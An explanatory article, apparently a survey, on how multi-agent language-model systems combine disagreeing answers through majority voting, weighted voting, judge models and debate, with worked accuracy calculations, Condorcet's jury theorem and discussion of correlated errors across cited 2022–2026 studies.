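# Arbitration among disagreeing AI agents: majority voting, weighted voting and reasoning arbiters

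## Disputed questions and what an arbiter must achieve on them

Some AI systems put the same question to several agents but must return one answer. An agent here is a language model, or one independent run of a language model, that produces an answer and usually the reasoning behind it. Agents often disagree, so the system needs a rule for turning their answers into one. The simplest rule is to count votes. Other rules give more weight to some agents or answers, or leave the decision to a procedure that examines the reasoning. An arbiter is any procedure that may return an answer other than the most frequent one.

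Suppose three agents get a school problem about someone who sells eggs at $2 each. Two agents work out that nine eggs are left to sell and answer $18. The third makes a mistake and gives a different answer. A majority vote picks $18, which is correct. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) used this example to illustrate voting among repeated runs of one model.

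Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, give an example in which a wrong answer wins the vote. Kate's friends eat 36 slices of cheese pizza and 24 slices of pepperoni, and three agents must work out how many pizzas to buy. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8. One agent correctly answers six, three of each kind. Another wrongly adds the cheese and pepperoni slices together first, as if every pizza had the same number of slices. The third wrongly counts Kate as an extra eater, although the problem only mentions what her friends eat.

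The egg problem and the pizza problem have identical vote tallies. An arbiter has to tell them apart, and we can calculate with simple arithmetic how well it must do this to beat the vote.

### Votes, weights and meta-reasoning

Wang and colleagues introduced a voting method called self-consistency. It runs one model many times on the same question (40 times in their main experiments), with some randomness in how the model picks its words, so the reasoning varies between runs. It then discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. In symbols, if the runs give answers a₁ to aₘ, the method returns the answer a for which the number of runs with aᵢ = a is largest. The method rests on the assumption that correct lines of reasoning, however different, tend to lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. Voting among different models works the same way.

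Despite its name, majority voting requires only that the winning answer get more votes than any other, which may be well under half. Software has to extract the final answer from each response and decide which answers count as the same. If it matches them carelessly, it can count a difference in spelling as a disagreement. Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026), in *ARBITER*, compare numbers by value, multiple-choice answers by letter, and algebraic expressions by mathematical equivalence. Voting also needs a rule for ties. Cai and colleagues use an arbitrary one, choosing the tied answer that appeared earliest in the sample.

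One family of alternatives to a plain vote weights each agent by a trust score based on its past performance. In *Agentic AI with Orchestrator-Agent Trust* (Roumeliotis, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), two vision models, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-VL, diagnosed diseases from photographs of apple leaves. A separate model that never saw the photographs made the final choice. It gave more weight to the agent whose stated confidence had better matched its accuracy on an earlier set of labelled images.

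Confidence weights apply to individual answers rather than to agents, so the same agent can count for a lot on one question and little on the next. Wang and colleagues tried an early version that weighted each sampled solution by the probability the model assigned to its text, adjusted for length. With Google's PaLM-540B on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, this scored 74.1%, against 74.4% for the plain vote. The model had given nearly the same probability to all its solutions, so their weights barely differed.

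Meta-reasoning means reasoning about the agents' reasoning. In *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought* (2023), a separate language model reads several complete chains of reasoning and writes a final answer with an explanation. It can combine facts from different chains, which is impossible when only final answers are counted. A language model that arbitrates by reading the candidates, each consisting of one agent's answer and its reasoning, is called a judge.

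These families overlap, because a weighted vote is also an arbiter in the broad sense if its weights can make a less frequent answer win. The same accounting therefore applies to all of them.

### Why only disputed questions matter

A question is disputed when at least two agents give different answers to it. If all the agents agree, an arbiter that selects among their answers has only one to choose from, so it returns the same answer as a vote.

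Yang and colleagues show this in their results on MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several facts from supplied passages. Three agents, built on small open models, agreed on 40.1% of the questions. On those, the plain vote, a judge and two versions of the researchers' own arbiter all scored 37.56%. More than six in ten of the unanimous answers were wrong, and none of the arbiters could correct them. Roumeliotis and colleagues had the same problem after fine-tuning their two vision models. When both models confidently named the same wrong disease, the arbiter had no dissenting answer to choose.

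Agents that disagree may all be wrong, which limits the accuracy an arbiter can reach on disputed questions by choosing among their answers. This limit, the oracle ceiling, is the accuracy of a selector that is right whenever any agent's answer is right. Computing it requires the answer key, so it can only be used for evaluation.

The gap between the vote's score and the oracle ceiling varies considerably. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested voting and two discussion formats on 2,450 medical questions. The systems scored between 41% and 42%, and the ceiling was 13 to 14 percentage points higher. On MuSiQue, Yang and colleagues found that 83.1% of the wrong votes came from questions where no agent had the right answer. The arbiters got none of these 1,410 questions right. The vote scored 29.8% on the whole benchmark,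 and the published shares imply a ceiling of roughly 41.7%. Even a flawless arbiter would therefore have left more than half of the questions wrong, and only better agents could have improved on that.

The ceiling can only rise as agents are added, even if no one could recognise the extra correct answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a large enough sample may include the right letter by luck, with worthless reasoning behind it. The gap between the ceiling and the vote therefore shows how much a perfect selector could gain, not how much a real one will. Often most of the available gain comes from cases where the runner-up answer is correct. Cai and colleagues sampled 24 solutions per GSM8K problem from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The vote scored 94.54%. A perfect choice between the two leading answers would have scored 97.27%, and including the third-placed answer would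 have raised that only to 97.88%.

Neither limit applies to an arbiter that can produce its own answer, for instance by running a program or querying a stronger model. Such an arbiter can correct a unanimous mistake, but it can also replace a unanimous correct answer with a wrong one, so the calculation must also include the undisputed questions.

### Rescues, regressions and the change in accuracy

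An override is an arbiter's replacement of the majority answer with a different one. It is a rescue if it replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and a regression if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. An override that swaps one wrong answer for another is neither. These definitions come from *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), which uses them to compare several kinds of override on competition mathematics. Other researchers call rescues and regressions correct and wrong flips, or recovered and degraded cases.

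The effect on accuracy follows directly. Where the arbiter keeps the majority answer, it scores what the vote scores. A swap of wrong for wrong changes nothing either. Each rescue adds one right answer and each regression removes one. Over N questions, then:

change in accuracy = (rescues − regressions) / N

This does not depend on how the arbiter works. Cai and colleagues, for example, ran their arbiter on three small or mid-sized models and three mathematics benchmarks. Of its 168 overrides, 78 were rescues, 35 were regressions, and 55 had no effect on the score, for a net gain of 43 answers.

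For an arbiter that only selects among candidates, the change in accuracy also equals the share of questions in dispute multiplied by the difference between the arbiter's accuracy and the majority's accuracy on those questions. Undisputed questions cancel out because the arbiter and the vote give the same answers there. The arbiter therefore improves on the vote only if it is right on disputed questions more often than the majority is.

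The accuracy an arbiter needs on disputed questions to beat majority voting depends on the agents and the task. On the disputed MuSiQue questions, the majority answer was right 24.6% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that it was right 44.0% of the time on disputed questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge benchmark. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) debate questions from six benchmarks, and found that the majority was right in 74.5% of the two-to-one splits. An arbiter that is right on 60% of disputed questions would therefore do much better than majority voting on MuSiQue, but worse in that debate.

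Suppose that 400 of 1,000 questions are disputed. The majority is right on 260 of them, only a minority is right on another 100, and no agent is right on the remaining 40. The majority's accuracy on disputed questions is then 65%, while an arbiter that always chose the correct answer when an agent had given it would reach 90%.

Arbiter A recovers 80% of the outvoted correct answers and preserves 90% of the correct majorities, while arbiter B recovers 50% and preserves 75%.

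| | Majority vote | Arbiter A | Arbiter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outvoted correct answers recovered (of 100) | 0 | 80 | 50 |
| Correct majorities preserved (of 260) | 260 | 234 | 195 |
| Right on disputed questions (of 400) | 260 (65%) | 314 (78.5%) | 245 (61.25%) |
| Rescues minus regressions | – | 80 − 26 = +54 | 50 − 65 = −15 |
| Change in accuracy over 1,000 questions | – | +5.4 points | −1.5 points |

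Arbiter B does worse than majority voting. It recovers half of the 100 correct answers that were outvoted, a gain of 50, but spoils a quarter of the 260 correct majorities, a loss of 65. The 40 questions that no agent answered correctly do not affect the comparison, whatever the arbiter does with them.

### The break-even ratio

The same reasoning gives a general test. Let M be the number of disputed questions on which the majority is right, and m the number with an outvoted correct answer. An arbiter recovers a share r of the outvoted correct answers and loses a share l of the correct majorities. It then makes r × m rescues and l × M regressions, and it improves on the vote when r × m is larger than l × M. Rearranged, the condition is:

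r / l > M / m

An arbiter beats majority voting only if the share of outvoted correct answers it recovers, divided by the share of correct majorities it loses, exceeds the number of majority-correct cases per minority-correct case. In the worked example, this threshold is 260 / 100 = 2.6. Arbiter A's ratio is 0.80 / 0.10 = 8, which is above the threshold, while Arbiter B's is 0.50 / 0.25 = 2, which is below it. To break even, B would have to recover 65% of the outvoted correct answers while still losing 25% of the correct majorities, or lose no more than about 19% of the correct majorities while still recovering 50% of the outvoted correct answers.

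An arbiter that overrides the majority at random is a useful baseline. If there are two answers and it switches to the minority answer on a fixed fraction of questions, it recovers the same share of the questions the majority got wrong as it loses of those the majority got right. The ratio of these shares is 1 however often it switches. Such an arbiter lowers accuracy wherever the majority is right more often than the minority. Overriding more often has no value by itself, because the benefit depends on which answers the arbiter overrides.

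He and colleagues report a real case similar to the worked example. Of their 1,754 questions, 686 ended in a two-to-one split. By their count, the minority was right in 175 of these and the majority in the other 511, which gives a break-even ratio of 2.9. (The count has no category for splits in which both sides were wrong. If there were any, the true break-even ratio would be lower.) GPT-4o, acting as judge, recovered 70 of the 175 outvoted correct answers (40%) and spoiled 94 of the 511 correct majorities (18%). Its ratio was about 2.2, and accuracy fell by 1.37 points. The researchers' own arbiter, a small statistical classifier, recovered only 39 outvoted answers but spoiled just 9 correct majorities. Its ratio was above 12, and accuracy rose by 1.71 points.

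The threshold also varies between tasks, even with the same three agents. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the majority was right on 61 of the split questions and the minority on 54, which gives a threshold of 1.1. On WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, the counts were 129 and 21, which gives a threshold of 6.1. An arbiter with a ratio of 3 on both benchmarks would help on CommonsenseQA but hurt on WinoGrande.

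This is a good reason to publish r and l separately, so that someone with a different set of agents can compare them with a local estimate of M / m. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) does something close to this for a model that answers each question once with a tool and once without. Two conflicting answers have no majority, but the answer without the tool can serve as the default. The arbiter kept the default in 60–81% of the cases where only the default was right, and switched in 51–71% of the cases where only the tool-assisted answer was right. In one subgroup of questions, the two figures were 86.5% and 72.5%. The arbiter therefore switched wrongly in 13.5% of the cases where only the default was right, and the ratio of correct to wrong switching rates was 72.5 / 13.5, or about 5.4. In that subgroup, using the arbiter beats always keeping the default unless the default is the only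 right answer more than 5.4 times as often as the tool-assisted answer is.

Values of r and l measured on one task may still not hold on another. Ji and colleagues found that a judge is worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones on questions where few candidates are right, so an arbiter's shares can change with the mix of questions.

### What "right in disagreement cases" can mean

Reports on arbiters often give a percentage for how often the arbiter was right when agents disagreed. The phrase has no fixed meaning, because researchers divide by different things. The trained version of AgentAuditor, the arbiter that Yang and colleagues built to compare lines of reasoning at the points where they diverge, has all of the following scores on MuSiQue:

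| Share right, counted over | Score |
|---|---|
| All questions | 34.2% |
| All disputed questions | 31.9% |
| Wrong votes where some agent had the right answer | 64.8% |
| Overrides only | 25.8% |

The arbiter raised accuracy by 4.4 points over the vote, a gain smaller than the 64.8% alone suggests but larger than the 25.8% does. The low score on overrides is compatible with that gain because most overrides on this benchmark were harmless. The published percentages imply that, for every 1,000 disputed questions, the arbiter made about 500 overrides. About 130 were rescues, a little under 60 were regressions, and the other 300 or so replaced one wrong answer with another.

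The share of outvoted correct answers that an arbiter recovers is the most misleading of these figures on its own, because it leaves out regressions, the correct majorities that the arbiter overturns. On TriviaQA, an ordinary judge recovered 53.0% of outvoted correct answers and the trained AgentAuditor recovered 47.7%, but the judge lowered overall accuracy from 59.9% to 58.5%, while AgentAuditor raised it to 63.4%. Based on the published scores, the judge overturned an estimated 28% of the correct majorities on disputed questions, and AgentAuditor about 5%.

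Some studies treat only the closest votes as disputed. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), five language models decide whether a logical argument is valid, and the theorem prover Z3 steps in when they split three to two. That happened in 76 of 960 cases. The prover overrode the majority 30 times and was right in 19 of them, for a net gain of eight answers, or 0.8 points. Votes of four to one are disputed too, but the system kept the majority answer there, so the study doesn't show how the prover would have done on them. With only two possible answers, every override is either a rescue or a regression, so here, unlike on MuSiQue, an arbiter must be right in more than half of its overrides to gain anything.

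The apple-leaf study by Roumeliotis and colleagues uses yet another denominator, the cases where the arbiter disagreed with a given agent. With only two agents, every disagreement between them is a tie, so the researchers had no majority to compare the arbiter with and compared it with each agent separately, on 160 test photographs. When the arbiter disagreed with Qwen-2.5-VL, it was right in 21 of 22 cases, or 95%. When it disagreed with GPT-4o, it was right in 16 of 36, or 44%, and the overall scores imply that GPT-4o was right in 19. Overall, the arbiter scored 85.6% and GPT-4o 87.5%, a gap of three photographs, which is too small to rank the two with any confidence. So although the arbiter was right in 95% of its disagreements with Qwen-2.5-VL, it did no better overall than GPT-4o alone.

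## When majority voting is hard to beat

An arbiter beats majority voting only if correct answers are outvoted often enough for its corrections to outnumber the correct majorities it overturns. For idealised agents, we can calculate how often correct answers are outvoted using Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), which also helps explain why majority voting does well in practice.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

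Condorcet's jury theorem describes how likely a jury is to reach the right verdict by majority vote. It assumes that there are two possible answers, one of them right, and that every voter has the same probability p of choosing the right one. It also assumes that the voters are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If p is above one half, a larger jury (with an odd number of voters, to avoid ties) is always more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If p is below one half, accuracy falls toward zero instead.

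The exact figure comes from the binomial formula. For an odd number n of voters, we add up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n.

If five agents are each right 70% of the time, exactly three are right with probability 30.9%, exactly four with probability 36.0%, and all five with probability 16.8%. The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time, 14 points more than any one agent. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single agent.

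### Why each vote should count equally

Suppose that neither answer is more likely than the other before anyone votes, and that p is 0.7. An agent is then 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely to vote for an answer if it is right as if it is wrong. So each vote for answer A multiplies the odds on A by 2.33, and each vote for B divides them by the same number. Opposing votes cancel out, and only the margin matters. If the leading answer is d votes ahead, the odds that it is right are:

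(p / (1 − p))ᵈ to 1

These odds favour the leader whenever p is above one half. A rule that uses only the votes therefore cannot do better than choosing the leader, and unequal weights could only reduce accuracy. An arbiter needs other information to do better than majority voting, such as the agents' reasoning or the result of a calculation.

Equal weights are best here because every vote provides the same amount of evidence. If some agents are more accurate, their votes should count for more. If two agents tend to make the same mistakes, the second one's vote adds less evidence than the first's.

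Gains over majority voting can be small even outside these ideal conditions. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, tested a rule that combines sampled answers by delegation, without an answer key. It beat the majority vote by 1.5 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and by 2.24 points on the questions they classed as non-trivial.

### More than two options

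With more than two options, an agent can be right less than half the time and still help the vote, because the wrong votes can split. Suppose five agents face a question with four options, and each picks the right option with probability 40% and each of the three wrong options with probability 20%. If a coin toss settles ties, the right answer wins about 51% of the time. If all the wrong votes went to one option, as they must on a two-option question, it would win only 32% of the time.

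Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a general version of this. The right answer only has to be the most likely single answer, however low its probability. Let Δ be the gap between its probability and that of the most likely wrong answer, K the number of options and N the number of independent, identical agents. If N is larger than K/Δ², then:

P(vote right) ≥ 1 − exp(−N × (Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

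The right-hand side approaches 1 as N grows, but the guarantee applies only to large groups. In the example, K is 4 and Δ is 0.2, so it requires more than 100 agents. For a group of five, we have to add up the cases, as above.

### Disagreement is normal even when the vote works

Five independent agents, each 70% accurate, disagree on about 83% of two-option questions. They are all right with probability 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, and all wrong with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. The table shows how reliable each kind of vote is and the break-even ratio (correct majorities per outvoted correct answer) that an arbiter must exceed to improve on it.

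| Vote | How often it occurs | Majority right | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17.1% | 98.6% | – |
| 4 to 1 | 38.9% | 92.7% | 12.7 |
| 3 to 2 | 44.1% | 70.0% | 2.3 |

The majority is right on 81% of all disputed questions, so an arbiter that was right on 75% of them would lower overall accuracy by almost five points. The case for intervening is much stronger when the vote is three to two, because the majority is then no more reliable than a single agent. The FregeLogic system happened to intervene only on these votes, using a theorem prover.

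The amount of disagreement among agents doesn't show whether their majority vote is reliable. Five agents at 30% accuracy would disagree just as often as five at 70%, because swapping right and wrong answers doesn't change how the votes split. But the majority in the 30% group would be right only 16% of the time.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, take the perspective of a user who sees the votes but doesn't know the right answer. They define "visible dissent" as a vote with at least two agents on each side, so a lone dissenter doesn't count. With five agents, each right 70% of the time, only three-to-two votes qualify, and these occur on 44% of questions.

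As the number of agents, n, grows, a correct majority and visible dissent both become nearly certain. The correct majority approaches certainty faster only when the agents' accuracy, p, is above 0.8. For large n, the probability of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(p(1 − p)))ⁿ, and that of a unanimous or nearly unanimous vote roughly like pⁿ. The two shrink at the same rate when 2√(p(1 − p)) = p. Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives 4(1 − p) = p, so p is 0.8.

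When each agent is right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is more likely than visible dissent (at least two agents dissenting) in a group of any size. Below 80%, visible dissent becomes more likely once the group is large enough, which takes 6 agents at 60% accuracy, 14 at 70% and 32 at 75%. Dissent is also common above 80%. With 20 agents at 90% accuracy, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two agents dissent on about 61% of questions.

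The crossing point is no reason to stop adding agents, because a vote can be split and still be correct. But a narrow margin justifies some doubt. With 14 agents that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but 84.5% of the time after an eight-to-six vote.

All these formulas apply to a question on which every agent has accuracy p, but a benchmark average can combine questions of very different difficulty. Sasahara and colleagues give an example in which 14 agents have an accuracy of 0.51 on half the questions and 0.89 on the other half. The average is 0.7, but the order of a correct majority and visible dissent is reversed compared with a set where every question has an accuracy of 0.7.

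### Voting and debate on seven benchmarks

In a multi-agent debate, agents first answer alone, then read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for several rounds. A majority vote normally decides the final answer. If debate beats a single agent, the improvement could come from the discussion or from having several votes. Choi and colleagues separated these effects by also counting the votes before any discussion.

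The experiments used five copies of one small open model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B, on between 100 and 300 questions from each benchmark. They covered three forms of debate. In the first, every agent read all the others' answers; in the second, each read only some of them; in the third, a central agent combined the answers. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for the first form after two rounds. In HellaSwag, agents choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, and in HH-RLHF, the more helpful or less harmful of two texts.

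| Benchmark | Qwen alone | Qwen vote | Qwen debate | Llama alone | Llama vote | Llama debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 73.2 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic | 49.0 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 37.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
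| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 67.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 44.4 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Average | 72.0 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

With both models, the vote improved on a single agent by more than the debate did on average, and no other form or length of debate had a higher average than the vote. But much of the vote's lead comes from the two mathematics benchmarks. With Qwen, debate was slightly ahead on average across the other five. Many of the gaps are tiny. On formal logic, for example, Qwen's debate got only two more of the 126 questions right than its vote did. So the results are better evidence that voting accounts for most of the benefit of debate than that voting beats debate on every kind of task.

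Smaller tests with stronger models gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate 94.0%, and the two tied on HellaSwag. With three copies of GPT-4 on four benchmarks, no debate beat the vote by more than 0.7 points. In another test, the small Qwen agents played different roles, such as doctor or mathematician, and the results were mixed. The best debate beat the vote 84.2% to 82.4% on professional medicine, but the vote won 93.7% to 89.0% on GSM8K.

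Some earlier evidence for debate may have come from careless answer extraction. When Choi and colleagues extracted GSM8K answers with the software from an earlier debate study, debate beat voting 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told the agents to put their final answers in a fixed format, voting beat debate 94.0% to 88.7%.

The table gives a rough check on Condorcet's theorem. Five independent agents at 81.4% should reach about 95% by majority vote even on two-option questions. Qwen reached 99% in arithmetic, where wrong answers can scatter over many different numbers. On HellaSwag, agents at 78.8% should have reached about 93% but reached only 80.3%. Separate runs of one model on a given question can be independent in the theorem's sense, but the model's accuracy varies from question to question. If it nearly always gets some questions right and nearly always gets others wrong, a majority of five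 will be right about as often as a single run. Across a benchmark, the agents then appear to make the same mistakes together, which voting can't fix.

### The argument that debate doesn't raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for their results. In their model, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example, because it goes up and down but stays the same on average.

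We can picture each agent's beliefs as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer, the agent draws a ball at random and puts it back. In each round of debate, it looks at everyone's answers, including its own, and for each answer adds one ball of the matching colour to its urn.

Suppose five identical agents each start with ten balls, seven of them in the colour of the right answer. Each agent is right with probability 0.7, so we expect 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 of the five answers to be right. After the round, an agent's urn holds 15 balls, and we expect 7 + 3.5 = 10.5 of them, still 70%, to have the right colour.

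The same thing happens with any starting numbers. If an urn holds S balls, a share p of them has the right colour, and the agent reads n answers, then the expected new share is:

(pS + pn) / (S + n) = p

The share does change in any particular debate. If four of the five answers are right, it rises to 11/15, or 73%, and if only two are right, it falls to 9/15, or 60%. Averaged over all possible debates, the rises and falls cancel out.

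This result applies to each agent's chance of being right, not to the accuracy of the final vote, which the debate slightly lowers in this example. The majority is right 83.7% of the time before the debate, and 82.6% of the time if the agents answer again and vote afterwards. During the debate, all five agents add the same balls, so their beliefs move up or down together. A fall in the shared belief reduces the majority's accuracy more than an equal rise increases it.

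The argument depends on two main assumptions. The first is that a wrong answer persuades an agent exactly as much as a right one, because the agent only counts answers and never checks the reasoning behind them. The second is that the agents whose answers it reads have, on average, the same belief it does. This second assumption holds when identical agents all read one another's answers, but it can fail when each reads only some of the others' answers.

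If right answers were more persuasive than wrong ones, debate would tend to increase belief in the right answer. To see how much this could help, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop any Qwen agent from changing its answer once it was right. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68.3% instead of 50.0%. This method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answers. Two practical versions used the majority answer in place of the right one, for instance by having each agent adopt it 30% of the time. With two rounds of debate, both raised average accuracy over the seven benchmarks from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still slightly below the 76.9% for a vote without debate.

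The martingale model fits some of the data well. On HellaSwag, the Qwen agents' average accuracy stayed at about 79% through five rounds. But the model fits the mathematics results badly. On the arithmetic questions, average accuracy fell from 81.4% when the agents worked alone to 54.0% in the first round of debate, and to about 49% after that. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 77.4%, and then to about 73%. A martingale shouldn't fall like this, so reading other agents' answers seems to have made the agents worse at these tasks.

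### The argument that debate does help

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite theoretical conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, each agent has beliefs about how to interpret the task. In the pizza problem, for example, one interpretation is that only Kate's friends are eating, and another is that Kate is eating too. The correct interpretation is the one most likely to lead to the right answer.

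Agents then treat one another's responses as evidence about the interpretation. A response supports the correct interpretation if an agent would be more likely to write it under that interpretation than under any other. In the model, at least one agent gives such a response at the start, and responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed. Hu and colleagues argue that, under these assumptions, belief in the correct interpretation and accuracy both grow from round to round.

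The models therefore differ mainly in what agents take from one another's responses. In the urn model, two wrong answers always outweigh one right answer, whereas in the model of Hu and colleagues, one clear explanation can outweigh several poor ones because its influence depends on its content. The assumption that at least one agent starts with correct reasoning also excludes many of the hardest cases, such as the many MuSiQue questions on which no agent had the right answer.

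Even if we grant these assumptions, the proof has a gap. It treats the accuracy of the first vote as at most the average accuracy of the agents, plus a small correction that becomes negligible in large groups. But by Condorcet's theorem, the correction is 14 points for five independent agents who are each right 70% of the time, and it grows towards 30 as agents are added. At best, then, the proof shows that debate beats a typical single agent. The step from one round to the next is also doubtful. A round with one helpful response may be better than a round with none, but the agents still might not improve, because several misleading responses may outweigh the helpful one.

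Hu and colleagues had seven copies of a model debate for up to ten rounds, mostly on tasks where the agents judge other texts, such as deciding which of two responses follows an instruction better. Debate beat majority voting in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, lost in 6 and tied in 1. Most of the gains were small. The largest was 4.1 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the instruction-following benchmark LLMBar. The largest loss was 7.8 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on judging whether statements about sport are plausible. Averaged over all combinations, debate was ahead by only 0.3 points, while the standard errors on the individual scores were mostly between two and four points.

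The two studies' results conflict less than their theories do. Both tested the text versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and Hu and colleagues found that debate with those models did better than majority voting in four comparisons and worse in four. Their best evidence for debate comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did better with debate on all six benchmarks. That might mean stronger models are better at recognising a good argument, though GPT-4 showed no clear gain from debate in Choi and colleagues' tests. All of these models are now far behind the best available.

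Debate can also destroy information that an arbiter could have used. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult judging tasks, the number of correct agents initially varied widely between groups. By the second round of debate, the agents in most groups were either all correct or all wrong. An arbiter that selects among the agents' answers would therefore do better to use their answers from before the debate.

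### Voting or consensus

Agents in a debate can either negotiate until they reach a consensus or keep their separate views and vote at the end. *L-MAD* (2026) compared the two rules on legal reasoning. Voting did significantly better with models of about 8 billion parameters, while consensus generally did better with models of 30 billion or more.

*L-MAD*'s explanation is that smaller models give in too easily. When they have to agree, they tend to adopt the first or most common line of reasoning even if it has a basic flaw, while larger models use the negotiation to check one another's work. That fits the disagreement between the two theories of debate, since the urn model describes agents that follow the crowd and the interpretation model describes agents that can recognise a good argument. But more discussion isn't always better, even when agents change their minds. Choi and colleagues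 cite an earlier comparison of decision rules in which more rounds of debate lowered performance, and in their own results the Llama agents' average score was lower after five rounds than after two in all three forms of debate.

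## How shared errors let a wrong answer win the vote

Under Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote is accurate if each agent is right more often than not and the agents make their mistakes independently. Language models often violate both conditions. A model gets some questions wrong on most attempts, and extra votes from that model then make the wrong answer more likely to win. Different models often make the same mistakes too, because their developers train them on similar data with similar methods. Replacing some runs of one model with runs of another can help if the question misleads only the first, but not if both have learned the same error.

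### Questions on which extra votes do harm

The jury theorem applies to one question at a time. A model that scores 84% on a benchmark may be right 95% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Voting raises accuracy on the first group and lowers it on the second. A vote among three runs scores 86.5% overall, because it removes most of the occasional errors on the easy questions. With nine runs the score falls to 85.3%, and with very many it approaches 80%, because the vote gets nearly all the hard questions wrong.

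Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found a similar pattern in real data. They asked models whether an AI system's work met one written requirement, for example that a coding assistant must read a file before editing it. Human annotators had already determined the correct answers. The coding tasks were harder, partly because the logs of the assistant's work averaged about 49,000 tokens (word fragments).

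GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, checked about 170 coding requirements nine times each. Peng and colleagues then split the requirements by whether most of the nine calls were right. On the 80.2% where most were right, voting soon brought accuracy close to 100%. On the other 19.8%, it made things worse:

| Votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 19.8% | 10.5% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
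| Change in overall score (points) | – | +0.6 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −3.6 |

The accuracy of zero at nine votes follows from how the groups were defined. The same nine calls decided which group a requirement belonged to, so every requirement in the smaller group had at most four right answers out of nine, and a vote among all nine had to be wrong. The single-call accuracy of 10.5% is more informative. If each call had been a coin toss, single calls in this group would still have been right about 36% of the time. The actual rate was much lower because the model kept making the same mistake.

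GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the six models tested that did not score higher on coding with nine votes than with one. The other five gained between 0.6 and 4.0 points. The overall score gives equal weight to met and unmet requirements, but about 83% of the coding requirements in the full benchmark were met, so a few persistent errors on the unmet ones can lower the score a lot. Most of the gains came within three to five votes, and Peng and colleagues suggest starting with that many.

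### The effective number of voters

For panels of different models, we need to measure how much their mistakes coincide. Every agent answers the same list of questions, and we record 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. The error correlation of two agents is the correlation between their lists of 1s and 0s. It is 0 if knowing where one agent is wrong doesn't help predict where the other is wrong, and 1 if both fail on exactly the same questions. We write ρ for the average error correlation over all pairs of agents.

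Suppose that n agents have the same error rate, and let σ² be the variance of one agent's list. To get the variance of the share of agents that are wrong on a question, we add n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², and divide by n²:

variance = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the agents are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. A panel of m independent agents would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of voters:

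m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine agents with an average error correlation (ρ) of 0.5 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8 independent agents. A hundred such agents count as 1.98. The number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 2 here, however many agents we add.

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli calls the models judges, but they act as agents, since each gives its own answer and the panel counts the votes. Each model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one chosen by most of 100 human annotators.

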